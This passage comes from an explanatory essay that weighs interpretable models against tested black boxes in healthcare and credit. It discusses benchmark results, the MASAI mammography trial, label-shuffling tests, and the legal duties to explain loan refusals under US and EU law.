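A new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, makes the claim harder to defend. Developers train it in advance, and it then takes a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts the remaining labels without further training. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) compared one such model, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. The older methods included EBM, an additive model in the same family as the GA2M, and CatBoost, a boosted-tree method. The comparison also included TICL³, the team's own hybrid.

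| Collection (number of datasets) | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TICL³ | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 (69) | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite (38) | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| TALENT (181) | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena (98) | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.3% | 83.9% |

The additive model performs fairly well against boosted trees, which were the strongest black boxes for tables when Rudin first made her case. It matches CatBoost, a boosted-tree model, on two collections and is behind by 0.9 and 2.0 points on the others. But it trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, or 14 to 51 more errors in every 1,000 cases. On 119 datasets that required predicting a quantity, its average error was about a quarter larger than TabICLv2's.

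These results don't directly refute Rudin. The team limited training to 1,600 rows per dataset, which may favour a model that has already learned from other tables. The collections also mix many kinds of problem, while her claim concerns noisy ones, and the comparison leaves out the optimised rule lists and small trees she favours. Still, a hospital with a small dataset can no longer assume that a readable model will match the best black box, so it has to try both.

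The hybrid narrows the gap to between 0.3 and 1.6 points, but it is only partly readable. For each new case, it adds a local correction to a simple linear model, using up to 400 similar cases that TabICLv2 helps to select. The user sees exactly how each feature contributes to the final sum, but not how the features affected the choice of similar cases. The local correction, which depends on that choice, raised accuracy on ten of the datasets from 76.1% for the linear model alone to 89.9%.

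### Images and text

A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin and Carlson (2019) nevertheless claimed in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that people can nearly always find a model that is both accurate and interpretable, even among deep neural networks.

Supporters of this view use as their main example for images a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, it might match the head, throat and feathers to stored examples, called prototypes, and add up the similarities. The sum determines the answer, so the matches are part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

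That report concerns her own group's work. The network is also less transparent than a rule list. A person can see that it matched one head to another, but the network learned the measure of similarity it used. The design would still help people notice some spurious cues. If a chest X-ray model used a hospital's tag as a prototype for pneumonia, a radiologist could see the tag.

By 2025 Rudin was distinguishing more sharply between noisy problems and others. Labelling a photograph of a chair isn't noisy, because the correct label is always "chair". She accepts that enormously complex networks dominate such image tasks, as well as language tasks. Medical images don't fit neatly into either group, because a scan may not show for certain whether a patient is ill.

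There is even less evidence for readable models that work with text. Developers can turn documents into features for a simple model, as Caruana and colleagues did with summaries of doctors' notes, but the result depends on what the summaries leave out. This approach also works only when the output is a prediction. A general-purpose model that drafts a treatment plan has no fixed list of inputs that a scorecard could add up.

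### Flaws that people can see

A readable model can rely on a bad cue just as a black box can. The GA2M learned the asthma pattern from the same data as every other method. The Florida rule lists, like COMPAS, had much higher false-alarm rates for Black defendants than for white ones. Rudin and colleagues say they don't recommend using the list itself. They say their point is that people can criticise the list because they can see it.

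Their broader reply is that "understandable models have understandable flaws". In their experience, users seldom accept the first readable model they get, because they notice things to fix. Newer software can find every small decision tree whose accuracy is close to the best. In one case it found 1,365 such trees for the Florida data, and an expert could search them for one without the flaw.

This reply depends on the reader recognising a flaw. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. The flaw in the hospital model that underestimated Black patients' needs would be harder to spot. A readable version might have contained only sensible-looking terms, since the fault lay in using cost as the label.

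The researchers also didn't have to use a readable model on patients to discover the asthma problem. They read one model and inferred a fault in another. A developer could do the same today: train a GA2M, look through it for suspicious patterns, and then repair and use a more accurate black box. However, the black box may have learned something that the readable model did not, which is what worried the original team.

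People may also think they understand more than they do, and Caruana and colleagues warn that readers will be tempted to take the graphs as showing causes. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second how doctors treat very old patients, but either could be an accident of the data. The graph shows exactly how the model's predicted risk changes at those ages, but not why patients die. Caruana and colleagues reply that a black box probably contains similar jumps, which nobody would see or question. They did not measure how often readers are misled, which would take experiments with users.

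### What Rudin would require

Rudin doubts that companies will adopt readable models on their own, because few customers would pay for three rules they could copy. Some companies say they keep their models secret to stop people from gaming them. She replies that a well-designed score should be hard to game, since anything that raises a credit score should also make the borrower more creditworthy.

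She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The ban would probably rule out selling secret tools for predicting rearrest, but it would not stop a hospital from using a black box that was clearly more accurate. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers would then know how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing an interpretable model for their task, although the comparison would be reliable only if the test was.

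## The view that thorough testing matters more than explanation

Many researchers in medicine and medical ethics accept black boxes more readily than Rudin does. They think a hospital should use whichever model helps its patients most, and should identify that model through careful testing. In their view, requiring explanations could harm patients by keeping an effective model out of use or making a poor one look trustworthy.

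### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and lithium for mood disorders for half a century while its mechanism remained uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that such cases are normal in medicine and that black-box models should likewise be judged by whether they work.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate in advance whether it will stand, so their explanations are a good reason to trust them. Medical knowledge of causes is much patchier, and a plausible theory can be a poor guide to what helps patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In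 another trial, of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A got more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, so researchers stopped it early. About half the drugs that enter phase III, the large trials before approval, fail there.

Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several illnesses may be unable to say exactly why, and another doctor might decide differently. A model's accuracy is at least easy to measure. If a hospital rejects an accurate but opaque model for a simpler, less accurate one, some patients will go undiagnosed. London thinks anyone who prefers the simpler model must show what benefit makes up for the missed diagnoses.

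London also disagrees with Caruana and colleagues about the asthma rule. London thinks the model was right about the risk to asthma patients under the care they usually received. The mistake would have been to use it for a different decision, who needs intensive care. London would approve each model only for the decision it has been tested on, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

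This explains the error well but is a less convincing argument against reading the model. A trial that let the model decide whom to admit could have exposed the danger only by sending asthma patients home. The original researchers found the danger by reading a rule, without putting anyone at risk.

### Reliability as a reason for trust

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this view a philosophical basis that they call computational reliabilism. They argue that doctors are justified in believing a black box's results, such as chemotherapy doses, if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process.

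It is hard to know whether a process is reliable. Durán and Jongsma accept four kinds of evidence, which Durán and a co-author had proposed for computer simulations. Developers can compare the outputs with known solutions and experimental data, check whether a result depends on an arbitrary feature of the model, review earlier successes and failures, and ask experts to judge the results.

An explanation from a second algorithm can't replace this evidence of reliability, because the user would then need a reason to trust the second algorithm, which may be just as hard to follow. The argument is weak against a short rule list, which needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma also accept that transparency can add to the evidence of reliability.

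They don't think a reliable result settles what to do. If a model warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics at once, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can say they are putting safety first. Doctors therefore need to explain the treatments and their risks to the family, but not the algorithm.

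Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of this convincing but still saw reasons for fear. A practical difficulty is that a system that has been reliable at one hospital may not be reliable at another. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

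### Explanations that reassure without informing

In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) share Rudin's doubts about post hoc explanations, but they would often keep the black box, without requiring explanations, rather than replace it.

Babic and colleagues say that post hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", because users feel that they understand the model better when they don't. Like Lipton, they warn that explanations can be unstable. Explanations may not help after an accident either, because a device can contain several black boxes and an investigator would have to piece together several approximate accounts. They add that a legal requirement to explain would favour models that are easy to approximate, which could reduce accuracy in fields such as image recognition and genetics.

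Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also argued in 2021 that explanations of single predictions give false reassurance. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi warned that advice that seems transparent can make people overconfident. She would keep explanations for audits, where specialists use them to look for flaws and biases in a model, but she objects to using them to persuade a doctor that the model is right about a particular patient.

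*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues against this view that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working knowledge of a model and make doctors who use it more accurate. That is a claim about how people behave, so only experiments with clinicians can settle it.

### Tests before anyone relies on the model

External validation is the usual starting point, though it can't reveal a model's reliance on a cue that the new hospitals share with the old ones. Evaluators should fix the cut-off beforehand and test it along with the model, because the cut-off can fail even when the model still ranks patients well. Vangala and colleagues chose cut-offs for their pneumonia models using images held back from the training collection. On the official test images, these cut-offs gave a balanced accuracy that was on average 8.3 percentage points lower than the best cut-off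 for those images would have given. A hospital can choose a new cut-off using its own patients, but it then needs to test that cut-off on other patients.

The next step is to score each subgroup separately and report the worst result as well as the average. But scores for small groups are noisy. Suppose a model catches 90% of cases in each of 20 subgroups, and the test data contain 38 cases from each. By chance, the model will appear to catch only about 80% of cases in the worst subgroup, on average. A low score is therefore a reason to collect more cases from that group before concluding that the model fails there. Evaluators also can't score a group that nobody has identified.

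Stress tests can check a particular cue more directly than either of these methods. Besides removing the cue, evaluators can reverse its connection with the answer, as Müller and Berens (2026) do in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. In one of their tasks, the model has to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue is the patient's sex. If most men in the training data have fluid and most women don't, the test data can have the opposite pattern, so a model that relies on sex will do badly. But someone has to suspect the cue and label the images for it, and the result applies only to that cue.

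Software can help testers identify features that may wrongly influence a model. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use an image generator with thousands of internal settings, many of which control a recognisable feature such as skin colour or lighting. Their tool uses attribution methods to find the settings that seem to affect the tested model most. It varies these one at a time and records how much the model's output changes. It then uses a second AI model to judge whether the changed feature should matter to the task. In tests of a model that detects glasses, changes to eyebrows and sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes changed its answer.

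The search can find only cues that the generator can vary, and the second AI model may be wrong about which features are relevant. The search also depends on explanation methods to narrow down thousands of settings, which is close to the use Ghassemi recommends.

### Retraining a model on false labels

Biomedical datasets often contain many measurements from few sources. A laboratory might photograph thousands of bacteria from ten strains, some of which are resistant to an antibiotic. If images of every strain are in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by learning to recognise each strain and memorising whether it is resistant. This gives it no basis for predicting whether an eleventh strain is resistant.

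Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, propose a test for this problem:

1. Train the model on the real labels and record its accuracy on the test data.
2. Shuffle the labels among the strains, so that all the images of one strain still share a label, which may now be false.
3. Train a new copy on the shuffled labels, and score it against those same labels.
4. Repeat this for every possible shuffle, or for a large sample of them.

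The result is a p-value:

p = number of shuffles with accuracy at least as high as the real accuracy / total number of shuffles

If the model has learned a real sign of resistance, copies trained on false labels should do worse, and p will be small. If the copies do just as well, the original accuracy is no evidence that such a sign exists.

The team first tried this on handwritten digits, which took the place of strains. The digits 0 to 4 formed one class and 5 to 9 the other, a division with no visual basis. There are 252 ways to put five of the ten digits in the first class. A small network got 98.5% of the test images right, but p was 0.91, because most of the false divisions were as easy to learn as the real one. The team then rotated the digits in the first class by about 10 degrees, which made the classes visually different. Accuracy rose only to 99.7%, but p fell to 0.008.

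They also applied the test to published microscope images and spectra of bacteria. The spectra record how a sample scatters laser light.

| Task | Ways to assign the labels | Accuracy | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance, from images | 252 | 72.0% | 0.31 |
| Gram type (a basic division of bacteria), from images | 120 | 76.1% | 0.34 |
| Two species, from images | 126 | 77.0% | 0.048 |
| Two antibiotic groups, from spectra | 6,435 | 80.1% | 0.015 |
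| Methicillin resistance, from spectra | 10 | 80.2% | 0.80 |

All five accuracies are between 72% and 81%, but the evidence behind them differs greatly. The last accuracy, 80.2%, is unconvincing because eight of the ten possible ways to label the five strains gave an accuracy at least that high. But with only ten labellings, p can't be lower than 0.1, so no model could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Five strains are too few to show that the spectra contain no sign of resistance.

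A low p-value doesn't rule out a spurious cue. In the digit experiment, the network passed by detecting a rotation that the researchers had added, and it would have passed in the same way if a tilted camera had caused the rotation. The model that reads hospital tags would pass too. Shuffling the labels among its 10,000 patients would break the link between the tag and pneumonia. The retrained copies could then do little better than the 90.1% they would get by always answering "no", so the original's 98.1% would look like strong evidence.

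A high p-value is also hard to interpret. A more powerful network had a p-value of 0.34 on digits rotated by 45 degrees, even though the rotation was a real difference. Wadduwage and colleagues suspect that the network was powerful enough to learn the false labels almost as easily as the true ones.

Testing every shuffle can take a long time, but on the spectra, 1,000 of the 6,435 shuffles were enough for a stable result. On the resistance images, starting from a pretrained network cut the time from almost 11 hours to under half an hour. The test requires the training data as well as the model, so a hospital can't run it on a finished product.

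### The MASAI trial

All these tests score a model's answers, but a prospective trial follows new patients and measures what happens when doctors use the model. MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme, is among the strongest examples.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in that programme. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the trial included 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For about half of them, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial team is based.

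*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.1 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. A later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%.

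Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the final results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. The AI group had 12% fewer of these. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

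*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% reduction in interval cancers, which news reports including those from AusDoc and ecancer credited to AI, was not statistically significant. The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning it tested whether AI-supported reading was worse than standard reading by more than a set margin. The safer conclusion is that radiologists with AI did about as well on interval cancers with much less reading, and found more cancers at screening. The same caution applies to AusDoc's report of 27% fewer interval cancers of the generally more aggressive types, since this is a breakdown of an overall difference that chance could explain.

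The trial supports London's argument because it could measure these benefits without anyone explaining how the system calculated its scores. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so MASAI did not test the system on its own. The marks on suspicious areas are also a simple kind of explanation, and the trial can't show how much they helped because it tested them together with the scores. It also did not compare the system with a readable model or measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

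### Other places, later versions and rare failures

MASAI tested one product in one country's screening programme. Supporters of testing would repeat such studies elsewhere and keep checking the system in routine use. The European panel cites non-randomised studies in which detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI-supported reading, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines the use of AI across Germany. These studies cover more settings, but without random assignment it is harder to be sure the AI caused the difference.

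Unlike a drug, software also changes after a trial. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the two were almost the same (44.5% and 45.0%). Even an apparent improvement like this can change which women get a second reading, because in MASAI a score of 10 sent a mammogram to a second radiologist. Developers can rerun every new version on stored cases, but they can learn how radiologists respond to the new scores only by observing the new version in use. A large change may justify a new trial.

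Rare failures are harder to catch through testing. Suppose the AI causes a serious error in one of every 50,000 screenings on average. With roughly 53,000 women in the trial's AI group, there would be about a 35% chance of seeing no such errors. A programme that screens a million women a year would have about 20 of them each year.

London's answer to all these problems is to keep auditing systems after release. A hospital can see within days that a new scanner has changed the average risk score or the number of alarms. Measuring accuracy takes longer, because an interval cancer may not appear until long after the screening. By then the same error may have affected many other women. Monitoring limits the harm from a fault that earlier tests missed, but some patients have to be harmed before anyone can see the fault. This is the strongest reason for also looking inside the model, provided that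 doing so finds such faults.

### Medical-device rules, and an exception

Many devices have reached hospitals without a trial of this kind. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared most AI devices through its 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show, usually without a clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Many of these devices were also black boxes. Müller and Berens now list FDA oversight of AI devices among the frameworks that stress robustness, fairness and transparency.

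Babic and colleagues want the FDA to ask for well-designed trials of at least some higher-risk devices, and to judge each device by how it performs when its intended users operate it. They would also let users change an input and see how the output changes, which is a small stress test using one patient's data.

They make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses a model to decide which patients are eligible, they would choose a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if a black box were more accurate. They think a fair procedure justifies some loss of accuracy.

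## The view that people and supervisors are owed reasons

Many lawyers, consumer groups and supervisors think a fair procedure matters in any automated decision that seriously affects someone, not only in rationing dialysis. They think the person should get reasons even if the model is accurate and giving reasons doesn't improve it.

### What a refused borrower needs

Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants. That average is useful to the lender, which makes thousands of loans, but a refused applicant can't tell from it whether she is among the other 5%. The lender may also have confused her file with that of someone who defaulted. The model could then work as intended and still refuse the wrong person, and she may be the only one able to spot the mistake.

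If she were given reasons, she could correct an error like that, contest a judgement she thinks is wrong, or change something and apply again. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. People who seek recourse accept the decision and want to know how to get a different one next time. People who contest a decision believe they would have repaid, and they need evidence to overturn it. Information that helps with one may be useless for the other.

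A supervisor needs to know the reasons for a model's decisions to judge whether a firm is obeying the law. The attorney general of Massachusetts couldn't have objected to Earnest's use of college default rates without knowing that the model used them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that if nobody can see why an algorithm made a decision, consumers can't challenge errors or discrimination, and the firms that use it may escape scrutiny.

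Public authorities can cause the same harm. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families. Officials relied on the results because the "computer said so" and could offer no further insight.

The claim that people are owed reasons is a moral one, so no accuracy figure can refute it. But whether the reasons firms give help anyone to correct, contest or change a decision is a factual question.

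### The American duty to give specific reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders since the 1970s to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must state the principal reasons and can't simply tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards. The official commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, but it needn't explain how or why they counted against the applicant.

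In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the duty to give reasons applies in full to lenders who use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2022), this included models so complex that the lender can't identify the reasons for a refusal. On that reading, a lender that can't explain a model's refusals can't lawfully rely on them.

A second circular, CFPB (2023), dealt with the checklist of sample reasons that comes with Regulation B. The Bureau said lenders may tick a sample reason only if it accurately and specifically describes the real reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough.

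Both circulars have been withdrawn. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the 2022 circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the law, gives the same date for both. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complex models. A lender could now argue for a looser reading, but it would have to persuade a court. Some states are adding their own duties. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

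American law therefore allows black boxes in lending as long as lenders give accurate reasons. If post hoc explanations are sometimes wrong, as Rudin argues, so are some of the notices based on them. A readable model avoids that problem, but its reasons can still be of little use to the applicant.

### One refusal, worked through

Take an invented lender that scores applicants on four features and approves anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant named Ana gets 80.

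| Feature | Points available | Ana's value | Ana's points | Average applicant's points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | Under 2 years: 5; 2 to 10 years: 20; over 10 years: 35 | 1 year | 5 | 25 | −20 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None: 40; one: 25; more: 10 | One | 25 | 35 | −10 |
| Yearly income | Under $20,000: 10; $20,000 to $40,000: 20; over $40,000: 30 | $30,000 | 20 | 23 | −3 |
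| Share of card limit in use | Under 10%: 50; 10% to 50%: 30; over 50%: 10 | 30% | 30 | 28 | +2 |
| Total | | | 80 | 111 | −31 |

The attributions come from a standard method, Shapley values, which starts with the average score, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and takes the average change for each feature. In a model that only adds up points, the order makes no difference, so each attribution is Ana's points for that feature minus the average applicant's. The attributions add up to the whole gap between her 80 points and the average of 111.

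The lender prints the three features that lowered Ana's score, starting with the one that lowered it most: short credit history, a recent late payment and income. The commentary on Regulation B accepts a very similar method, in which the lender lists the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. It also allows a comparison with applicants who only just passed. If those applicants average 21, 31, 20 and 30 points on the four features, Ana's income no longer counts against her and drops off the notice. The listed reasons can therefore change while the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same.

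All three printed reasons are true, and the arithmetic behind them is exact. But they don't tell Ana how to get the loan.

| If Ana changed only this | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history reaches two years | 95 | Refused |
| No late payments | 95 | Refused |
| Income above $40,000 | 90 | Refused |
| Card use below 10% | 100 | Approved |

She would pass once her credit history exceeded ten years, even if nothing else changed, or once it reached two years and the late payment expired. The only change she could make this month is to pay down her card. The notice leaves that out because the attribution measures how she differs from the average applicant, and her card use is slightly better than average. To know what would change the decision, she needs to know how far she is below the pass mark and how many points each feature could still add.

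The notice could also lead her to check the wrong entry for errors. If the late payment was somebody else's, removing it would still leave her at 95 points. If the lender's card figure was out of date and she was really using 5% of her limit, correcting it would get her the loan, but nothing on the notice suggests checking it.

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which evaluates how language models explain denied requests, cites earlier research showing that changing a feature named in a printed reason often can't alter the decision. In its own tests, the explanations failed even though people could read the rules in full. But it also cites user studies in which people given a single reason obtained recourse as often as people given a counterfactual, a statement of what change would have reversed the decision. So the problem may matter less in practice than Ana's case suggests.

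A counterfactual for Ana would be that the lender would have approved her if she had used less than 10% of her card limit. That is clear advice for her next application, but it gives her no grounds to argue that this refusal was a mistake.

### A €10 phone contract at the Court of Justice

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people access to the personal data that firms hold about them. If a firm makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 lets the person contest the decision and ask for human intervention. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that Article 22 can apply to credit agencies as well as lenders, because an agency's score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

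Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its introductory recitals. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required firms to disclose only the weights that apply across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual, since income might carry half the weight overall while credit history decided that person's case.

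The CJEU largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information, and lost in October 2019.

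By then the company had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the refusal. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, nevertheless concluded that the company had done enough. CK then took the city to a Vienna court, which asked the CJEU what information the company owed her.

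An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended that the company give CK the personal data used, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. So that she could check that this information was true, the company would also give her a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It can't refuse because the system is too complex. Sending a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different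 data would have changed the result. In Ana's case, the sentence about her card would be such a statement.

The CJEU based its ruling on people's right to contest a decision, reasoning that they can't properly exercise that right if they don't understand the reasons for the decision. It added that a separate part of Article 15 lets them check whether their data are correct. This would let Ana find the outdated card figure even if the explanation didn't mention it.

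A firm that claims a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. According to Górski, American courts were more lenient in a case about COMPAS, accepting the secrecy of its formula because the decision also had a separate rationale.

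The ruling still leaves firms some choice over what to disclose. Several changes to an applicant's data might have reversed a refusal, and the CJEU did not specify which a firm should mention.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers another way to get reasons for a credit decision. It covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

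### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The Act imposes its main duties on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model can be both.

| Article | Duty | Date for credit assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Providers must make a system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly | 2 December 2027 |
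| 14, human oversight | Providers must design a system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86, right to an explanation | Deployers must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to an adversely affected person who asks | 2 August 2026, with important limits |

The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones most of Chapter III, including Articles 13 and 14. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

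Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so the postponement doesn't cover it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026.

However, Article 86 may have little practical effect before December 2027. It covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Read literally, this exemption could also exclude many existing systems from Article 86, though a court might interpret it more narrowly.

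Borrowers may not need Article 86, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive takes its place for credit. Articles 13 and 14 won't give borrowers reasons directly, since they cover what providers owe deployers. They could still help a bank employee who has to review a refusal, because the employee needs to understand the output well enough to disagree with it.

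### What bank supervisors ask of a model

Bank supervisors also need to know whether a bank understands its own models, because errors in many loans at once can threaten the bank. US guidance from 2011 asked banks to subject models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough knowledge and independence to find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. US regulators revised their model-risk guidance in 2026 but left out generative AI, so a bank that wants to use a language model in lending can't rely on it for how to validate the model. The bank would still have to give specific reasons for any loan it refused.

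The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, published *Managing explanations* in 2025. The paper observes that existing rules on model risk seldom mention explainability but often assume it, for example when they require banks to document their models and have them independently reviewed. Complex AI models may be unable to meet these requirements, and common explanation methods can be inaccurate or unstable. The paper suggests that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank manages the risks, for instance through closer monitoring and human oversight. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit complex AI to certain risks or set a minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

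This is close to the testing view. The paper treats explanation as one way to control risk, and supervisors may accept other safeguards instead. A refused borrower's right to reasons is less flexible, because a lender can't withhold those reasons on the grounds that its model is more accurate.

Rules written for supervisors may not help customers much. Górski cites research that found banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough. The banks used interpretability mainly to improve their models and focused less on explaining decisions to customers.

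### A "regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that technical explanations can formally satisfy the law without giving a borrower anything to act on, and calls this a "regulatory fiction". Methods such as Shapley values were built for developers. In earlier studies, even lawyers struggled to use the output, because it looked nothing like the facts, evidence and chains of argument they normally work with.

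Górski would ask for a justification instead. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a description of the neurons firing behind the verdict. A bank should likewise set out the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and why they lead to a refusal. It couldn't just report the scoring system's negative result, any more than a judge could just report that an expert had decided the case.

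Such a letter would be easier to understand and to answer. But a bank could write a respectable justification for a decision its model made on other grounds, much as the admissions officers spoke of "leadership". The CJEU guards against this by insisting on the procedure "actually applied". The borrower can rely on a justification only if someone checks it against what the model did.

In a more technical criticism, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that three common explanation methods can't show that a decision was wrong. Here "wrong" means that the applicant's true chance of repaying, given her correct data, was on the other side of the lender's cut-off.

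A counterfactual might show that the lender would have approved someone almost identical to Ana. If two such similar people should get the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the approval. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That looks absurd, and probably means that the lender's model is off somewhere near her case. But its estimates may be right in her own case, or off by too little to change the decision. The third method, Anchors, looks for a few conditions that almost always settle the decision in similar cases. It too can reveal a problem without showing that Ana's own decision was wrong.

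These proofs assume that the common-sense rule is correct, which it may not be. For example, a lender has a good legal reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are otherwise nearly identical.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the lender's development process could as easily have produced any of 100 models, and 30 of them would have approved Ana. If she should get the loan, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If she shouldn't, 30 are. So

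chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

which here is 30%. This is a good reason to have a person look at her case. It doesn't mean that her actual refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusing her was correct, then the lender happened to pick a model that got her right.

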